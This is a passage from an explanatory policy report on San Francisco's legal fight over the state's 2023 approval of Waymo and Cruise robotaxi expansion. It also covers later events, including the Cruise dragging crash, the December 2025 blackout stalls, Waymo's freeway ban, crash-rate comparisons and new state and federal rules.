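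The city applied for a rehearing on September 11. By then the fire department had written more than 75 reports about the two companies, up from 55 at the August hearing. The city argued that the commission had used the wrong procedure, neglected its duty to protect the public, and skipped an environmental review that state law required.

Its complaint about procedure rested on the commission's rules, which reserve advice letters for requests "expected neither to be controversial nor to raise important policy questions". By August, Waymo's application hardly fit that description. The commission had also heard from the fire chief without making that evidence a formal part of the case. In an earlier dispute over a power line in Ventura County, the commission had withdrawn an approval made by advice letter, partly because it had failed to address the fire risk.

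Los Angeles made a similar complaint about Waymo's next expansion. The commission replied in its *Order Denying Rehearing of Resolution TL-19150* (2024) that the short procedure is proper wherever an earlier decision has authorised it, as the 2020 decision had. This is a reasonable reading of the rules, but it means that even a highly controversial request can go without a fuller hearing.

This reasoning also relies heavily on the rulemaking process, where the city was supposed to raise its objections, and that process has moved slowly. In January 2026, Commissioner Matthew Baker introduced a new rulemaking meant to "establish and refine" the rules for driverless passenger service, according to the transcript of the CPUC's *Prehearing Conference* (2026). That August, CPUC staff were still approving Waymo's expansions under the 2020 decision.

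On safety, the city relied on the state law governing passenger carriers, which lists promoting "carrier and public safety" among its purposes. It argued that the DMV's approval set the maximum the commission could allow but did not require the commission to allow that much. The DMV had approved Waymo's operational design domain on November 9, 2022, nine months before the vote and before most of the reported incidents involving Waymo, so it could not have weighed most of them. The commission had itself written that passenger safety and public safety depend on each other, which made it harder to leave one of them to another agency.

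The two sides also disagreed about whether police could ticket a car with no driver. The commission had told Los Angeles that cities could enforce the vehicle code. San Francisco called this a clear error. As the law then stood, a ticket for a moving violation was a kind of arrest, and the driver went free by signing a promise to appear in court, which a computer can't do. The exception was a ticket based on a red-light camera, which the city could send by post. The commission was right that cities had the authority, but they had no way to use it for most driving offences.

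The environmental claim covered more than pollution, because California requires public agencies to study a project's likely effects, including those on emergency access, before approving it. The city cited research suggesting that ride-hailing increases car trips by 43 percent, partly by drawing people away from transit, cycling and walking. Extra trips could delay buses, and even electric cars shed particles from their tyres and brakes. In August, the commission had called the effects too speculative to study and said that it needed data from the new service to decide whether a review was necessary. The city replied that the law exists to make agencies look for harm before they approve a project.

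The commission denied the rehearing and the stay on November 8, 2023, but rewrote its environmental reasoning. According to San Mateo County's *County of San Mateo's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19150* (2024), the commission now held that approving the service was not a "project" under the law, because it would not foreseeably change the physical environment, and that an exemption for passenger services would cover it anyway. The county thought the exemption was meant only for public transit.

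San Francisco took its challenge to the state Court of Appeal on December 11. It filed its environmental claims separately with the California Supreme Court, where they were still pending in October 2024. A Waymo spokesperson told The Robot Report that the company was disappointed by the challenge but confident it could keep serving the city safely. At the November 2024 hearing, the city argued that "there are no guardrails" (Atkins, 2024, *SF Urges Calif. Panel To Rethink Waymo City Approval*).

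The Court of Appeal ruled for the commission on January 14, 2025. Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion* explains that the city's case was very hard to win because judges presume the commission's findings are correct and overturn them only if "no reasonable person" could have reached them. The court held that the commission could sensibly leave road safety to the DMV, which knew far more about it, and could choose its own procedure. It also noted that no one, including the city, had challenged the 2020 decision that set the rules.

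The three justices rejected the city's crash rate as an "extrapolated number" from limited data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo's San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court's Safety Nod* (2025). They accepted that Waymo had a good safety record because its driverless cars had been in few incidents, most of them minor. Because the court applied a deferential test, its ruling shows only that the commission's view was reasonable on the evidence it had, not that the cars were safer than human drivers.

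The court also found that isolated traffic violations didn't undermine the permit, because the commission denies or revokes permits only for "repeated or egregious" violations. But police couldn't ticket the cars for moving violations, so it's not clear how anyone could have compiled an official record of repeated violations.

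## What has happened since on the disputed points

When the commission approved the two services in August 2023, it said regulators could still restrict or revoke a permit if the cars caused trouble, and the DMV restricted Cruise eight days later.

### Cruise's last months on the road

On August 17, 2023, a Cruise car drove through a green light and collided with a fire truck that was crossing with its lights, siren and horn on. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out that road rules required the car to yield. The DMV intervened the next day, and Cruise had to halve its active fleet, according to The Hustle's *Where there’s smoke, there’s an autonomous vehicle blocking a fire*.

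A much worse crash followed on October 2, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but still struck them. It stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and then tried to pull over. It dragged the person 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), and halted only because it detected something odd in its own motion. The city usually wanted stopped cars to leave the traffic lane, but this car had failed to recognize that someone was underneath it.

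Cruise did not tell regulators everything at first. The DMV said that Cruise showed it a video that ended at the car's first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed that account. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and SFCTA notes that the CPUC also suspended Cruise's permit. In 2024, the CPUC imposed a $112,500 penalty over the withheld information, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

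Regulators could undo an approval, and did so 75 days after the vote. But they acted only after a serious injury, and they depended on the company for the facts. Dozens of written complaints from firefighters had not stopped the same company from expanding in August.

### Waymo off the freeways

The DMV took a narrower step against Waymo three years later. On November 11, 2026, it barred the company's driverless cars from California freeways under both the deployment and driverless testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

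KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that three Waymos had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another had apparently tried to get past a traffic break, in which a highway patrol car slows all the lanes behind it. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* places the incidents on Highway 101 and Interstate 280. Cars had also driven into work zones on May 18, which led to earlier restrictions and a recall of nearly 4,000 vehicles. The November order therefore came after a first fix had failed.

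*Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California order does not apply. The DMV said the restriction would stay until Waymo showed that it had taken effective corrective action. As of December 5, 2026, there was no news that the DMV had lifted it.

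This case supports the commission's argument better than the Cruise case does. The DMV cited the danger to road workers rather than an injury, and it limited where the cars could go but did not restrict service on city streets. San Francisco had asked for a similar kind of limit in 2023, but wanted it in place before the expansion.

### Interference on ordinary days

It is harder to tell whether the cars now obstruct emergency crews more often. Incidents fell in early 2024, mostly because Cruise was gone, according to The Verge Today's *Driverless car chaos in SF is on the decline*, which cites fire department data given to the San Francisco Chronicle. Waymo's fleet has since grown several times over, and the later figures come from different kinds of records.

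San Francisco cited Waymo 589 times in 2024 for offences such as blocking traffic and parking in prohibited areas, with penalties totalling $65,065, according to Gizmodo's *San Francisco Hit Waymo With Hundreds of Traffic Citations in 2024*. With about 300 cars in service, that is roughly two citations per car in a year. The rate isn't alarming, but it is a poor measure of how often the cars obstruct fire engines, because a car that blocks one for three minutes has usually left before anyone could write a ticket.

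*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the CPUC on behalf of the city's emergency services, provides a better clue. The city identified six reported incidents involving driverless cars on Saturday, December 13, 2025, which the agency treats as a fairly typical weekend day. At least 829 Waymos were on the road a week later. If the number was similar on the 13th, there was about one report for every 140 cars. In April 2023, when Waymo had about 100 cars in use, the city logged 30 reports naming the company, or one a day.

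By this rough measure, each car causes trouble about as often as before, or slightly less, and the total has grown with the fleet. The comparison relies on a single Saturday, and the city collected its reports differently in the two years, so it could easily be off by a factor of two. It also covers every kind of complaint, not only those from emergency crews. Still, it is consistent with the city's concern in 2023 about the size of the fleet.

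The problem extends beyond San Francisco. On July 8, 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, wrote to the industry about a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, according to *Executive Director's Report* (Chang, 2026). Cars had driven into active scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and cones. The regulator called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that these were rare edge cases. It named no company, but its list of problems closely resembles the one that San Francisco's firefighters gave the commission three years earlier.

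### The blackout of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. By Waymo's count, its cars crossed 7,000 dark intersections without incident. But many other cars sent requests to remote assistance, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, so the cars waited where they were.

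Waymo told the commission that 829 of its cars were operating in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m., and that they made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. That is about two stops per car, though some accounts describe it as more than 1,500 stalled cars. The car eventually drove on after 96 percent of the stops. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo knew of 62 cars that its staff or tow trucks had to retrieve and two that emergency crews moved. The city's records show crews moving cars in at least four incidents.

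SFMTA describes three cases in which a Waymo held up the fire department:

- The first crew to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 p.m., found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it so that other units could get in.
- A disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance near Natoma and 7th streets. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- A Waymo fully blocked Grant Avenue as a second unit tried to reach a working fire. The first unit had already arrived.

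The 40-minute delay is far longer than the eight minutes that Engine 2 lost in 2023. The filing doesn't say that the delay harmed a patient, so the city still could not cite an injury caused by a blocked crew. According to the filing, the effects of the stalled cars are also hard to separate from those of the blackout. There were also seven reports of Waymos blocking Muni vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes.

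City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times that afternoon and evening, spending a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One dispatcher waited 53 minutes. A similar problem had occurred on June 8, 2025, when five calls over 38 minutes got no effective response until the mayor texted the company.

Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., more than three and a half hours after firefighters found the car at the substation. The suspension came too late to prevent many of the reports to the city, which were most frequent between 6 and 8 p.m. Philip Koopman, the engineer the city quoted in 2023, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the problem an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and said it should have stopped the service sooner. He also asked what would have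 happened in an earthquake.

Koopman's point explains why a rate per car misses part of the effect of fleet size. If cars got stuck for unrelated reasons, a larger fleet would need proportionately more staff but would otherwise behave like a small one. But a blackout gives hundreds of cars the same problem in the same hour, and each one that waits can trap others behind it. Sam Gebler, who leads the firefighters' union, said that when the first car in a line doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". *When Stopping Fails* (2026) notes a small example from 2023, when around ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in North Beach.

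Waymo apologised at a hearing of the city's Board of Supervisors on March 2, 2026. It said it had updated the cars to handle dead traffic lights better, changed how its staff respond to power cuts, and improved staffing for large incidents. KQED reported that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 cars. Waymo's representatives would not say how many staff the company had added, or commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" alerts directly into the cars' software.

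On July 4, 2026, Waymos stalled again in travel lanes, this time during the fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge, although the company had planned for the event with the city. Some ran out of battery, and other stalled robotaxis blocked the tow trucks sent to fetch them, according to Mission Local (2026). KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that more than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show. Waymo replied that it had served other large events successfully, including World Cup matches. The July failure had different causes from the one during the December blackout, so fixing how the cars treat dark traffic lights could not have prevented it.

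### Crashes over 82 million miles

The evidence on crashes has moved strongly in Waymo's favour. Waymo now reports 82.4 million driverless miles in the Bay Area through June 2026, and compares its San Francisco crash rates with those of human drivers:

| Crashes per million miles in San Francisco | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower |
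| Serious injury or death | 0.02 | 0.39 | 94% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.32 | 1.93 | 84% lower |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. The figures for human drivers come from police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles on the same types of road, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury rate upward because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

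These figures come from Waymo, whose researchers also wrote the main papers behind the method, and they depend partly on the company's choices. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 85 percent instead of 90. The choice of benchmark matters more. Waymo's injury crash rate for human drivers in San Francisco is 2.7 times its rate for those in Los Angeles, though its own cars do about equally well in both cities. Measured against the Los Angeles benchmark, the San Francisco cars would still have 73 percent fewer injury crashes.

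The data are also much better than in 2023, when the city tried to judge Waymo from two injury collisions in 1.9 million miles. Waymo's serious-injury rate now implies about two such crashes over a distance in which its benchmark predicts about 32. Even if the true expected number were seven, the top of the 95 percent range for a count of two, that would be 78 percent below the benchmark. Deaths alone are still too rare for a firm comparison. At one death per 100 million miles, average drivers would cause fewer than three over the 271 million driverless miles Waymo has driven nationwide.

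An outside study of crashes from 2021 to 2024 also found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than human drivers. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, read each crash report to decide whether a reasonable person would have told the police (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, *Rise of the machines*, 2026). They counted 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same places. The reduction was only 35 percent in San Francisco, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

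The institute's 35 percent doesn't contradict Waymo's 90 percent, because the institute studied earlier years and counted crashes with property damage as well as injuries. It found 81 percent fewer injury crashes across all four cities. Its method may understate Waymo's advantage, since many people fail to report crashes that a reasonable person would. But the study isn't fully independent, because the mileage came from Waymo, and other companies don't publish theirs. The researchers also warned that reading every report by hand won't remain possible as fleets grow.

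### What crash rates leave out

Some critics accept that the cars crash less per mile but object to how much they drive. One critic quoted by Streetsblog NYC (2026) argued that enough extra driving could lead to more crashes overall. Streetsblog SF (2026) cites a report that Waymos spend nearly 15 percent more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do.

The objection that Waymos add to total driving is weak for injuries but fairly serious for minor crashes. If Waymos have 90 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, they would have to drive ten times the miles they replace before injuries rose. With the institute's figure of 35 percent fewer reportable crashes of all kinds, 54 percent more driving would cancel the gain. San Francisco had cited research that ride-hailing adds 43 percent to car trips, and a similar rise in mileage would cancel most of that gain.

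Crash rates don't count obstructions in which nothing is hit, such as a car parked across a fire station door. In October 2023, SFCTA told its board that state and federal data collection captured none of the fire department's incidents. The 1,593 stops during the blackout would also not change Waymo's injury rate unless someone was hurt in a collision with one of the cars.

Improving one measure can even worsen the other. A car that stops whenever it is unsure will probably hit fewer people, but it will also block more ambulances. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that interference is a safety risk in itself because it delays crews and distracts them from the emergency. Waymo's crash record therefore addresses one of the city's doubts from 2023, but not the fire chief's complaint.

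### New rules, but still no vote for the city

A 2024 state bill, SB 915, would have let cities regulate driverless taxi services, but it died in the Assembly. That year the legislature passed AB 1777, which lets police send the manufacturer a "notice of noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The manufacturer must forward the notice to the DMV. The notice itself carries no fine, but it creates an official record of violations, which did not exist before because officers had no driver to ticket.

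AB 1777's emergency provisions took effect on July 1, 2026. According to GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026), companies must answer a hotline for emergency crews within 30 seconds, fit each car with a two-way voice link, and respond to emergency geofences, which mark areas that cars must leave or avoid. The hotline rule addresses the 53 minutes on hold quite directly. It would do much less about the battery problem on July 4, three days after the rule took effect.

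The DMV has also been rewriting its regulations. According to The Frisc, its older rules, from 2014 and 2018, required companies to report crashes and human takeovers from the software only during testing. A company carrying paying passengers could therefore have to give the state less crash data than one still testing. After the blackout, the department said it was also drafting standards for remote drivers, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. In February 2026, the SFCTA was still commenting on a second revision of the wider set of regulations.

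San Francisco wants the CPUC's current rulemaking, which opened on August 28, 2025, to require emergency plans that grow with each company's fleet, joint exercises with city agencies, and disclosure of where, when and for how long cars stop. The commission now receives detailed reports of these stops, which it lacked in 2023, but the city cannot see them because Waymo claims confidentiality. The SFMTA also told the commission that "collaboration with local agencies is most robust when a permitting decision is pending", which the fire chief had predicted before the vote.

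Representative Kevin Mullin's proposed AV Safety Data Act would make companies publish data on their mileage, unplanned stops and blocking of emergency vehicles, according to SFCTA. Mullin has also proposed a national version of California's emergency rules, which would give companies two minutes to comply with a geofence. Mayor Daniel Lurie and Fire Chief Dean Crispen support the proposal for national rules, The Voice (2026) reported.

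City officials disagree. Gebler said of the technology, "I just don't think this is ready right now". Supervisor Myrna Melgar considered Waymo's support system adequate day to day but not for a disaster, and Supervisor Jackie Fielder has called for more local control. The SFCTA still favours expansion in stages. Its *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) supplies the measures that were missing in 2023, including stops longer than two minutes, stops longer than 15 minutes, and vehicle retrievals. A company that did badly could drop back a stage without losing its permit.

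Mayor Lurie, who has promoted the city as the birthplace of self-driving cars, asks for less. In a letter to the state transportation secretary on July 16, 2026, he sought statewide standards for major events. Before operating at one, a company would have to show in tests that it can keep cars from being stranded in traffic lanes, adjust its service in real time, and share information with local agencies. He did not ask in the letter for a cap on the fleet or for the city to have its own permit.
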